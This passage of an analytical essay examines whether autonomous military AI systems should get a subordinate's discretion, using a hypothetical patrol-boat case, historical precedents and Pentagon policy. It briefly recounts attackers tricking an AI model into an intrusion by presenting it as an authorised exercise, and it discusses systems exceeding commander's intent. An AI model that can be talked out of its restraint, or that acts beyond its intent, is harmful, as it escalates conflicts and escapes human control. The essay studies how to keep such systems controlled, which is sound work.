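It was a fair complaint, but MacArthur also tried to fill the vacuum himself. In March 1951 the Joint Chiefs told him that Truman was about to propose talks on a settlement. MacArthur issued his own statement first, taunting China with its weakness and hinting at attacks on its territory, and Truman dropped the proposal. In April a congressman read out a letter in which MacArthur wrote that there was no substitute for victory. Truman dismissed him within days. MacArthur later told Congress, in a passage that Nielsen quotes, that "War's very object is victory". Clausewitz would have said that its object is the peace a government wants, which may require less than victory.

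Truman dismissed MacArthur about a month before his government formally adopted the smaller aim. MacArthur's offence was therefore more that he tried to set the objective himself than that he disobeyed a settled one. He did this in public and in opposition to Truman, who was moving toward the smaller aim.

The principle of maintaining the aim would not have prevented Washington's misjudgement of China, because the leaders who enlarged the objective were entitled to do so. Leaders are also supposed to select the aim well, but the UK Ministry of Defence says this depends on insight and foresight, and no procedure can guarantee those. The later failure was that the old aim lapsed before there was a new one, so the chain of command had no aim to pass down. An army of machines would not have written to a congressman, as MacArthur did, but it also would not have protested about the missing aim,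 and that protest was one of the few pressures on Washington to choose one.

### The Gulf, 1991

The Gulf War, like the Korean War, began with the aim of restoring a country that its neighbour had invaded. After Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked General Colin Powell, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for military options. Powell insisted on knowing the political objectives first, and Vego thinks he was right. The objective was to restore Kuwait's territory and sovereignty. President George H. W. Bush stopped the war on 28 February 1991, when the Iraqi army was out of Kuwait after about a hundred hours of ground fighting.

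The coalition could have gone on into Iraq, and the temptation was much like the one after Inchon. Vego argues that it held back because a larger aim would have tilted the regional balance of power towards Iran. Critics have replied ever since that Saddam Hussein stayed in power and that much of the Republican Guard, his best-equipped force, escaped. In 2003 the United States went back with the explicit aim of overthrowing him, believing, mistakenly in Vego's view, that a democratic Iraq would transform its neighbours. That war weakens the idea that going on in 1991 would have been easy, but it does not prove that stopping was right, since nobody knows how a march on Baghdad would have ended then.

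Washington had been clear about when to stop fighting, but it gave General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, little political guidance on the terms of the ceasefire. At the talks, he had to decide on the spot whether the Iraqis could fly helicopters, including armed ones. He agreed, and the regime used them to crush uprisings that spring.

### Who may change what

In both the doctrine and the history, whether a person may change an objective depends on their place in the chain of command. Political leaders may change the political objective. Commanders may change the military objectives they have assigned, as long as the new ones still serve the political objective. Subordinates keep to the objective they have, but under mission command they may change how they pursue it. The UK Ministry of Defence expects them to obey orders, to use whatever freedom their superiors have given them,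 and to act "purposefully in the absence of further orders". They may also report that the objective is failing, and a few officers have refused or delayed an order.

The case for this rule holds even if politicians are unwise, because units that each revised the aim for themselves would undo one another's work. The adversary would suffer too, because a government can credibly offer a ceasefire only if its forces will stop when told to, and an enemy who doubts they will has less reason to accept.

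The rule therefore requires that a change of aim reach the people at the front in a form they will believe. Until it does, a political leader's decision to pursue a smaller aim changes nothing there. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese army lieutenant, fought on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974. He had read leaflets announcing Japan's surrender in 1945 but thought they were an enemy trick. He laid down his arms only when his former commander came to the island and read him an order to stop. Judged only on maintenance of the aim, he was an exemplary officer, but he and his companions killed a number of islanders for a government that had given up the war decades before.

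### The strait after the government changes its aim

In the second stage of the strait case, the government has reduced its aim to a ceasefire line, as it was entitled to do, but headquarters cannot tell the boats. The boats are following the doctrine for a subordinate who has heard nothing new, and a human crew might well do the same. If they wreck the ceasefire by striking the radar battery, the fault lies mainly with whoever sent them out without deciding how long their orders would remain valid.

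One remedy is an expiry time. The commander could order the boats to withdraw after two hours without contact, but the enemy could then clear the strait by jamming their radios for that long. It would be better to let only the most dangerous permissions expire. After two hours of silence, the boats could no longer fire at the shore, but they would still patrol and defend themselves against attack at sea. The enemy could still protect the battery by jamming for two hours, and the boats might be lost as a result. Before the boats sail, the commander should weigh that loss against a strike made for an abandoned aim. A simpler measure would be for one of the ten boats to leave the strait until it regains contact, then return with current orders.

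The boats might also get news from other sources, such as a public broadcast announcing a ceasefire. They might be unable to tell whether it was genuine or faked by the enemy, which was Onoda's difficulty with the leaflets. A commander could instruct the boats in advance that unconfirmed news may lead them to act more cautiously but never more aggressively. After such a broadcast, they would stop attacking unless fired on and keep trying to reach headquarters. The government might then lose some boats or temporary control of the strait if the broadcast was fake, but it might lose the ceasefire if the boats ignored a genuine one. Under this rule, the boats would be following the commander's earlier decision about what to do when their aim is in doubt, rather than choosing a new aim.

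Even when a headquarters is in full contact with its forces, a change of aim may not reach its software. The officer has heard about the ceasefire line, but the decision-support system may still rank the strike on the battery first, using criteria the staff set the week before, when keeping the strait open mattered most. Staff hear about a new aim quickly from one another, but the software will use the old criteria until someone changes them. An order that announces a new aim should therefore withdraw the recommendations made under the old one and name the person who will update the criteria. The commander also has to review the risks accepted for the old aim, since a government that now wants only a ceasefire may tolerate far less risk.

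## The case for giving AI systems a subordinate's discretion

Under mission command, a captain who loses contact with his fleet is supposed to carry on, because he would be little use if he waited for instructions that could not reach him. People who favour delegating to machines argue that a patrol boat's software should also be allowed to carry on if it can judge the situation about as well as a captain can.

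Supporters also compare discretion with the alternative. Once the ten boats in the strait lose their link, no officer can consider the radar battery. The boats will follow either a fixed rule written before they sailed or broader guidance that lets them weigh what they find. A rule to fire on any radar that locks on would widen the war immediately, and the enemy could exploit a rule never to fire at the shore. Software with some discretion could take into account that the radar has tracked the boats for an hour without a launch, that the boats have room to move out of range, and that the government has so far left the mainland alone. Discretion might then be the more cautious choice.

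Machines may even have an advantage over people in exercising discretion. In the monograph *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael (2020), a U.S. Air Force major, reports the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that autonomous weapons could react more conservatively than soldiers, since they act without emotion and may have better sensors. A frightened crew might shoot first at a radar that is tracking it, while an uncrewed boat can wait for the enemy to shoot because it has no crew at risk.

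### Jamming, speed and the price of waiting

If the boats must ask permission before every shot, an enemy who can jam their communications can stop them from firing. Speed is the other practical difficulty. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that events across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace now move faster than unaided people can follow, and that forces need ways of exercising human authority "at machine speed". Michael cites two military lawyers, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who predicted in 2013 that the realities of combat would probably lead the United States to stop requiring a person to decide on each lethal attack.

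In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (May 2026), Annett and her colleague James Giordano, both of the U.S. National Defense University, argue that by the time an officer receives a request to approve a strike, software may already have limited the options by positioning the forces and ranking the targets. In the strait, the request might arrive when the boats are already within range of the battery because the software sent them there. Saying yes or no at that point gives the officer little control. This seems to be the best argument supporters of delegation have, and it applies equally when headquarters is in full contact with its forces.

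Speed is a weaker argument for delegating the choices that matter most here. An incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond, which is a good reason to let the boats shoot it down without asking. A decision to attack the mainland can usually wait minutes or hours, and if it can't, the reason is more likely to be a lost communications link than slow human thinking.

Refusing to delegate carries its own risks, and the American government has lately given them great weight. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, tells its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, but the strategy does not define the word. The sentence comes from a passage about how fast the department adopts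 AI, which goes on to order monthly figures on the speed of deployment, and it does not authorise a weapon to widen a war on its own.

Still, the strategy moves in that direction. It launches a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). It also calls for officials to approach trade-offs between risks as if the country were at war. A department that works this way will have less time to learn how a system interprets its orders before a commander has to rely on it.

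### The seven principles of mission command

U.S. Army doctrine bases mission command on competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Michael asks how each would apply to an autonomous weapon, which he pictures on a short or long tether. On a short tether, the weapon works beside a person who can interpret orders for it. On a long one, it operates for extended periods with little oversight, so programmers have to give it the orders, the intent, the rules of engagement and the law of war in advance. The boats in the strait sail on a short tether, but when the link fails they are on a long one, without anyone having decided to make that change.

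The requirement that a subordinate be competent applies well to machines. Armies build competence in people through hard training, and the equivalent for a machine is testing. Michael expects a weapon that works almost unsupervised to need much more testing.

Mission orders also support giving AI systems discretion, up to a point. They leave the method to the subordinate, and software is often good at finding one. But officers leave a great deal out of such orders because any other officer would know it. An order to keep a strait open, for example, would not include a warning against sinking a neutral tanker to do it.

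Only the part of shared understanding that consists of information carries over to AI systems. Michael treats shared understanding mostly as clear exchange between people and machines over a network, which helps while the network works. Army doctrine uses the term more broadly, to include the tensions behind a situation. The boats could have the same map as headquarters but nothing that explains why the government is avoiding the mainland.

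Programmers can easily encode an area, a time limit or a class of targets, but the commander's intent is harder to encode. Michael concedes that people are more likely than machines to grasp guidance that is not "easily programmable", and he would rather see a subordinate acknowledge an order in person than get a blinking green light. He was writing in 2020, and a commander can now give a language model the paragraph of intent as written, though the model may still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

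Disciplined initiative means following orders until they no longer suit the situation, then acting within the commander's intent. The case for giving AI systems this discretion depends heavily on whether software can recognise when orders no longer suit the situation, and only experiments can show whether it can.

Risk acceptance does not carry over at all. In Michael's account, the commander decides how much risk to run, and this determines how much initiative the weapon gets. That fits the American risk manual's rule on risk owners. Michael also expects that, with fewer troops in danger, the main risks will be escalation, harm to civilians and mission failure rather than harm to the force. An officer with no crew to lose has less reason to keep the boats out of the strait, so he needs to think harder about the wider war.

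Michael calls mutual trust perhaps the most important of the seven principles, and the main objection to the position depends on it. His own conclusion falls well short of treating the weapon as a lieutenant. He recommends the principles because they keep the commander as the final decision-maker.

### Writing intent into the software

Annett and Giordano propose giving machines something closer to the guidance an officer receives. Under Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), a commander would build intent and limits into the system beforehand instead of making it stop to ask for permission. Authority would then become "a continuously engineered property of the system". The plan relies on fixed constraints, weights that make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others, and degrees of human control that change with the circumstances.

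The weights are based on an idea from signal processing, where an audio engineer can separate a sound into slow and fast vibrations and turn some up and others down. Annett and Giordano treat a system's behaviour the same way. Its slow components seldom change, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and its fast components are reactions to local events. Let A(f) be the strength of the system's tendency towards behaviour that changes at rate f, and W(f) the weight that the commander's guidance gives to that tendency. Applying the weight to the tendency produces S(f), the resulting behaviour. If applying means multiplying, as in an ordinary filter, then S(f) = W(f) × A(f).

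Suppose, using invented figures, that the boats in the strait attack when the tendency multiplied by the weight is above 0.5, and that a radar locking on produces a tendency of 0.9. At sea the weight is 1, so the result is 0.9 and the boats fire. The staff has set a weight of 0.4 for targets on the mainland, so the result there is 0.36 and the boats hold fire. If two more batteries then lock on, the tendency rises to 1.5 and the result to 0.6, and the boats attack the mainland.

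A supporter could fairly answer that this is what discretion means, since a good officer would also take more risk as the danger grew. But a commander who thought that a low weight had put the mainland off limits would be wrong, because only a weight of zero or a fixed constraint would do that. Annett and Giordano allow for both constraints and weights, so somebody would have to decide which one protects the mainland.

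The scheme works less well in the second stage of the case, in which the government has reduced its aim to a ceasefire line. SYNTHComm keeps the mission steady by preserving the parts of the guidance that change slowly, and the aim is one of the slowest. Governments seldom change their aims, but they can do it in an afternoon. Boats cut off from headquarters would then keep to the old aim more firmly than to any other part of their guidance.

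The scheme has also grown more permissive. Annett and Giordano wrote in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) that AI systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent" and that choosing and engaging targets would require immediate human approval. They used the phrase "insubordination by algorithm" in *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (2025) for cases where a system does something nobody anticipated and exceeds its commander's intent. *Losing the Loop* (April 2026) still requires human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds. The May 2026 article calls the standard demand for human approval of lethal force "as obvious as it is wrong".

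The boats' instructions would therefore depend on the version. Under the 2025 version they could not strike the battery. Under the April version a first attack on the mainland would surely count as an escalation threshold, so they would have to stop and ask, but Annett and Giordano do not explain what the boats should do if nobody can answer. The May version would let them act on their weights. In *SYNTHComm* (2026), a handbook chapter from September, human intent and responsibility "remain primary", which could be said of all these versions.

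### A lock outside the model

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, a researcher on the governance of autonomous systems, proposes leaving the AI system as it is and putting a separate check between its decision and its weapons. His main reason is a cyberattack that came to light in November 2025. The attackers tricked an AI model into carrying out most of an intrusion against roughly thirty organisations by persuading it that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. If an enemy can persuade a model to abandon its restraint, the final limit should be one that persuasion cannot remove, ideally in hardware that the model does not control.

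Before any high-stakes action, the system would have to hold for a limited time, then abort if no authorisation arrived. How much it could do alone would depend on the stakes. It could move or collect sensor data freely, but a strike that risked irreversible harm would need a person's explicit approval. In each case, the system would act, hand the decision to a human, hold or abort.

Under this approach, the boats in the strait would hold and then abort, because a strike on the battery is irreversible and they cannot contact anyone. They could still move out of range, since Oktenli counts repositioning as a low-stakes action. Even if the government had changed its aim, the boats could not break the ceasefire by striking the mainland. The drawback, as with permissions that expire, is that the enemy might gain control of the strait by jamming the link.

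The lock depends on its list of what counts as high stakes. A list based on the value of targets or the number of civilians nearby might rate the radar battery low, since it is an ordinary military target. Someone would have to add that it stands on the enemy mainland. Oktenli also warns that harmless steps can add up to a harmful sequence, and a rule based on the stakes of each action only partly addresses this. Ten boats could each make a permitted move towards the shore and together look like the start of a landing.

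A force could use both schemes, with SYNTHComm shaping the software's preferences and the lock limiting what it can do. The boats would still have much less freedom than a captain. Oktenli says that slowing machines to human speed would give the enemy the advantage, but his design makes them wait for a human before the gravest actions. For the boats to be able to strike while cut off, a commander would have to authorise it before they sailed.

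### Eisenhower's advance permission

The United States once gave such permission for the use of nuclear weapons, a far graver step than attacking a radar. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) disclosed that President Dwight Eisenhower had approved instructions in late 1959 allowing top commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. According to Burr (2001), a historian at this archive of declassified documents, Eisenhower first gave such permission in the mid-1950s, for the air defence of American territory. He soon came to support broader instructions that covered other kinds of attack, and approved general guidelines in May 1957.

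The reasoning was much like the case for giving the boats discretion. A surprise attack might kill the president or cut his communications, and forces that could act only on his orders would then be useless. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, the 1959 instructions were meant for a nuclear attack after which immediate communications between the president and responsible defence officials "have become impossible".

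The permission had conditions, although censors have removed parts of the published texts:

- Strategic Air Command, the bomber force, had to establish through procedures approved by the president that a nuclear attack on the United States had "in fact occurred", and had to be unable to reach the Joint Chiefs, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*.
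- A February 1957 draft of the guidelines, which The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* summarises, limited the size and number of weapons and the military targets to what was necessary. It also required an immediate report to the president.
- The *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the commander to respect agreements with friendly countries when using weapons from their territory, and to warn crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

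Critics feared that a commander might start a nuclear war the president did not want. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a subordinate facing a large Russian military action could start one on his own initiative if he could not reach Washington. The political scientist Peter Roman later called the arrangement "Ike's Hair Trigger". Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific for RAND, reported that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander there, had in turn delegated similar authority to officers below him. Felt's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of most days, so losing contact, which sounded like an exceptional condition, was close to routine.

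Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, apparently kept the instructions anyway. No commander is known to have used them, but that is little evidence of how safe they were, since the emergency they were meant for never happened.

The precedent does show that a government can delegate a terrible choice in advance and still decide for itself when the permission applies. A comparable order for the boats might let them destroy a mainland battery if it had fired on them, two independent sensors had confirmed the launch, and headquarters had been out of reach for a stated time. Radar tracking alone would not be enough. Because jamming could put headquarters out of reach every day, the order would have to rely mainly on the launch.

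The two cases also differ greatly. The nuclear instructions to Strategic Air Command applied after an enemy had made the gravest possible escalation, whereas the boats would themselves be escalating. Eisenhower gave his permission to a few senior officers, any of whom could have decided not to use it. Software will fire when its conditions for firing are met, unless someone has also programmed in the reasons for holding back.

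Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a more deliberate version of the idea, an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems, modelled on the instructions patients leave for a time when they cannot decide for themselves. Commanders would first work through a fast engagement in a simulation slow enough for them to consider each decision, then sign for what the system may do. For slow systems, such as an underwater vehicle on a voyage of months, the simulation would be sped up. This answers much of the complaint that machines act too fast for human judgment, since people would do the slow thinking beforehand. But Devitt holds people responsible only for consequences they could reasonably foresee. If nobody rehearsed a strike on a mainland radar, the directive would not make anyone responsible for it.

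### Shared training and trust

Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, quote a definition of German mission command as a culture in which strict standards select the few fit to serve and a "special bond" then forms among them. According to Michael, Prussian and German officer candidates trained for three years, served for a time as non-commissioned officers and sat difficult examinations. A general could leave much unsaid in his orders because he knew how these officers would interpret them. Software has none of this history, so critics conclude that it would not understand the meaning behind a commander's stated intent.

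The natural reply is that a general values the bond mainly because it makes his subordinates predictable, and there may be other ways to make a system predictable. Staff can run a system through the strait case ten thousand times with small changes, which they could never do with a captain, and they can inspect the results before the war.

Some evidence suggests that trust in machines can grow. Michael cites a small survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of the soldiers who direct air strikes and artillery from the ground. The soldiers considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. However, the survey measured how much the soldiers trusted the aircraft, not whether that trust was justified, and the drones had remote human pilots.

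Testing replaces only part of what shared training provides. It covers the situations testers think of, but commanders rely on a subordinate's judgement most in unforeseen situations. A machine can also change faster than a person. Michael notes that every software update brings the supplier into the relationship between commander and machine. The Department of War now wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, so a commander who has exercised with the boats all spring may find them running a different model by summer.

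Mission command also requires subordinates to trust their commander. They take initiative because they believe the commander will back them if it goes wrong. Software does not need that assurance, which removes one cause of hesitation, but it also has no career to lose. A person therefore has to answer for what it does, as the rule of the responsible commander would require.

So the objection does not rule out delegation, but a commander should trust the system only in the kinds of situation in which someone has tested that version. Those are unlikely to include an unplanned attack on an enemy's mainland.

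### Whether automation ends mission command

Simonetti and Tripodi worry mainly about how senior leaders will behave. The networks that support autonomous weapons also let those leaders watch a battle from far away, and leaders who can watch tend to interfere. In the invasion of France in 1940, Germany's 7th Panzer Division made its own decisions, partly because nobody above it could follow events closely enough to make them. In Iraq in 2003, the whole chain of command above the 1st Marine Division could observe its advance, so the division had only as much autonomy as its superiors chose to leave it. In Afghanistan, the theatre commander often held the authority to approve targets even for squads and platoons. Simonetti and Tripodi expect AI to speed up observation and action but move decisions up to senior leaders, who may come to treat the software as an oracle and stop listening to their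 staffs.

Some armies may want automation to centralise control. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Michael quotes, thought that China and Russia saw it as a way to impose central control and bypass fallible subordinates, while Americans wanted it to empower pilots and junior leaders. Given Iraq and Afghanistan, this somewhat overstates how much Americans delegate, and a later Russian system complicates the contrast. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* describes that system, Svod, as meant to help lower-level units respond faster, partly because their officers had failed to make timely decisions in individual engagements. Automation can evidently either centralise or decentralise decisions. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* treats central and decentralised command as two ends of a spectrum, along which a force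 should move according to its mission.

A government may want escalation-sensitive choices to be made somewhat more centrally. Requiring a lieutenant to ask before attacking another country's mainland would do little harm to mission command.

Nobody can interfere with the boats in the strait while the link is down, but centralisation could still happen earlier, when someone sets the weights. Ten boats with the same software and settings would all apply one interpretation of the commander's intent, whereas ten captains might each read it differently. Annett and Giordano accept that command authority would shift in this way and want that authority to cover the design of the constraints. Much of the discretion that mission command gives a captain would then belong to whoever configured the software, possibly a staff officer or a contractor working months before the boats sailed.

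## The case for treating AI systems as tools under a responsible commander

On the second view of delegation, software cannot hold authority, so a commander cannot delegate any to it. He uses an autonomous weapon as he would a missile or a minefield, and he must foresee what it will do and answer for the result. If a contractor set the weights in the boats' software months before they sailed, the commander who sends them into the strait is responsible for those settings and ought to know what they are.

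American policy already describes command in these terms. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security, defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", so a machine such as a patrol boat cannot be part of it. The order also keeps commanders accountable as AI improves, but that clause concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy rather than the use of force.

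### What the commander answers for

In law, "command responsibility" means that a commander can be guilty of a crime his troops committed if he knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. The rule requires a subordinate who committed the crime, and software cannot commit one. Supporters of the tool view don't need the rule, because they hold the commander responsible for using the weapon himself. Criminal law is little help in the strait anyway, because the radar battery is a lawful target and striking it is not a crime, however far the war then spreads. The commander would answer to his superiors, who can take away his command.

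The US Navy applies a demanding version of this responsibility. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter on military ethics, gives the example of a captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship has a negligent collision. The Navy still relieves her of command, because she was supposed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. In Filler's view, a commander who lets a machine carry out an attack likewise remains responsible for it.

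Critics reply that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a complex AI system's decision because nobody can explain how the system reached it. Filler thinks they overestimate how well people can explain their own decisions. An officer under fire may also be unable to reconstruct his reasons afterwards. A machine can keep a record of the information it used and the options it rejected. The record does not make anyone accountable, but it gives investigators the evidence they need to hold a commander to account, and Filler concludes that AI can make responsibility clearer.

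He seems right about mistakes that leave a trace. If the boats mistook a harmless coastal radar for one that guides missiles, the log would show the software's confidence in that identification, and investigators could find out who had decided it was high enough. Responsibility for omissions is harder to trace. The log might list the radar's frequency, its range and the estimated chance of a launch, but not how the enemy would regard an attack on its mainland. An investigator would notice the gap but might never learn whose job it was to fill it. Accountability also works best for events that recur. Captains become more careful when a navy relieves those who have collisions, but a government has few general wars to learn from.

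Filler thinks the gravest danger is that commanders will surrender their own judgement to machines. He argues that critics should worry less that machines cannot bear responsibility and more that they may behave too unpredictably. Under the law of war, commanders should be able to foresee, within reason, what their weapons will do. Filler thinks it is wrong to use a system in a setting where nobody can foresee how it will behave, and for that reason he would sometimes prefer a simple system to a cleverer one. This standard closes much of the accountability gap that critics see, because a commander who says he could not have known what the machine would do is admitting that he used a weapon he did not understand. Filler writes that a commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable "has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it", a standard that is hard to meet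 when the supplier may replace the model every few months.

But even a perfectly predictable machine can start a wider war. If boats fire on every radar that locks on to them, their commander knows they will hit the mainland the first time a battery there tracks them, but may not know how the adversary will respond. For escalation-sensitive choices, the duty to foresee therefore has to include the adversary's reaction, which the commander can't learn by testing the boats.

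### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, incorporates much of the tool view by placing duties on people. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon must use appropriate care and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. Designers must build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

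Nobody has formally defined those words. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement changes with the circumstances. The standard does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander might meet it by choosing the area, hours and kinds of target beforehand, provided the weapon keeps to them.

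The Pentagon requires most autonomous weapons to pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research, together with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check that the design leaves room for human judgement and limits failures, and that there are plans to test the weapon against realistic countermeasures. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the reviewers verify that the tests succeeded, that operators have adequate training and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment requires a new review. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the reviews.

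Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the review, including semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks on bases and crewed vehicles, and supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vessels. The boats lose this last exemption if they lose their link. Their commander could not make them semi-autonomous by selecting "coastal radars" in advance, because the directive requires a particular group of targets, such as one flotilla, not a general class.

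The directive focuses mainly on unintended engagements, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Possible causes of failure include jamming, decoys, lost communications and unforeseen situations. The directive allows some risk of failure, since any weapon that is fired carries some.

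If the commander in the strait had approved strikes on mainland radars as routine self-defence, the boats would hit a target he intended. The strike would be inadvertent escalation but, oddly, not an unintended engagement, because the definition covers only what the weapon hits, not how the adversary responds.

It may also be unclear who is responsible when the situation changes between approval and attack. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts them individually and breaks the law of war, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original attack is responsible. By Filler's reasoning, he probably is, because tanks often scatter and he should have decided beforehand what the drones would do if they did.

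### How the rules work in practice

Outsiders know little about how the review has worked. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that "no weapon system is known to have gone through the senior level review process". In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had. The lack of public information could mean that no weapon needed the review, that the Pentagon kept the results secret, or that programmes bypassed it.

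More recent evidence concerns a looser set of rules, the six tenets of "responsible AI" that the Pentagon issued in a 2021 memo. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach people about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the uncertainty about monitoring matters because a commander who has to foresee what a system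 will do depends on somebody noticing when its behaviour changes.

The directive may soon change. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as its latest update. The White House's 90-day deadline for a new update passed in early September, but no revised text appears to be public. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the White House order also requires an annual review, which puts the directive on a fixed cycle for the first time.

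### Software that only advises

A revised directive could also cover decision-support systems, which the present one leaves out because they are not weapons. The omission makes sense if an officer who reads a recommendation still makes the decision himself, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this a flawed presumption in their policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*, and want the directive to cover such systems. CSIS raises the possibility of treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system itself. Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fit.

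The Pentagon is putting more of this software into service. In June it announced a network of AI agents for commanders, and its chief AI officer promised, in a statement carried by NDTV, to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". The value of that promise depends on how well people exercise their judgement after a machine has given them an answer.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait and killed both men aboard. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence. British investigators found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the crew's training had taught them to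 react quickly and trust the system. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had tracked as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

The Tornado's crew died even though a person had approved the launch. Formal approval is therefore weak protection when the approver has a minute to decide, one source of information and training that favours firing. More distrust of the software would not prevent every error, because officers can also go wrong by disregarding a system that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

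The best-known recent case comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, reviewing dozens a day, and thinking he added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the same reporting, which Project Ploughshares cites, the check often amounted to confirming that the target was a man. The officers understood that Lavender was wrong in roughly one case in ten. At that rate, someone who approved 50 of its targets a day would approve about five wrong ones, and checking their sex would catch few of them.

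The officers spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, describing Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, the 20-second reviews were due at least as much to policy as to psychology. They said the army had checked a sample of Lavender's targets early in the war and then given sweeping approval to use the rest. An officer with orders to produce more targets has little reason to examine each one, whatever he thinks of the software.

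### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can separate the influence of the software from that of orders. In 2024, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published one with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary, then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The experimenters also varied how they described the adviser and asked participants about their knowledge and experience of AI.

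People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and participants' confidence in themselves also mattered. The participants were members of the general public, in no danger and under no orders, so this pattern is a better guide to how officers would behave than the size of any effect.

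In a smaller study from the same year, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested decisions to kill. They showed volunteers ambiguous images in a simulated drone mission and asked them to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. These volunteers were also not trained officers, who might have resisted better or felt more pressure to go along.

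In both experiments, people judged whether an aircraft was friendly, a question with a right answer. An officer deciding whether to strike the radar battery has no such answer to find, and he will not learn from the next case that he was wrong. That could make deference more tempting, but neither experiment tested this.

### How a list of options settles the matter

The officer in those experiments at least knew what the choice was, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision-support systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In the staff version of the strait case, a system could do this without malfunctioning.

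Someone first has to turn the objective into a number that software can use to compare options. Suppose, with invented figures, that the staff score each option as 100 times the chance that the strait stays open for the next day, minus 2 points for each boat the force expects to lose. The software then drops every option with less than a 70 per cent chance of keeping the strait open and shows the officer the three highest-scoring options that remain.

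| Option | Chance the strait stays open | Boats lost | Score | Score after counting escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strike on the battery | 90% | 1 | 88 | 58 |
| Drone strike on the battery | 85% | 1 | 83 | 53 |
| Jam the radar | 75% | 3 | 69 | 59 |
| Move out of range and consult the government | 65% | 0 | 65 | 60 |

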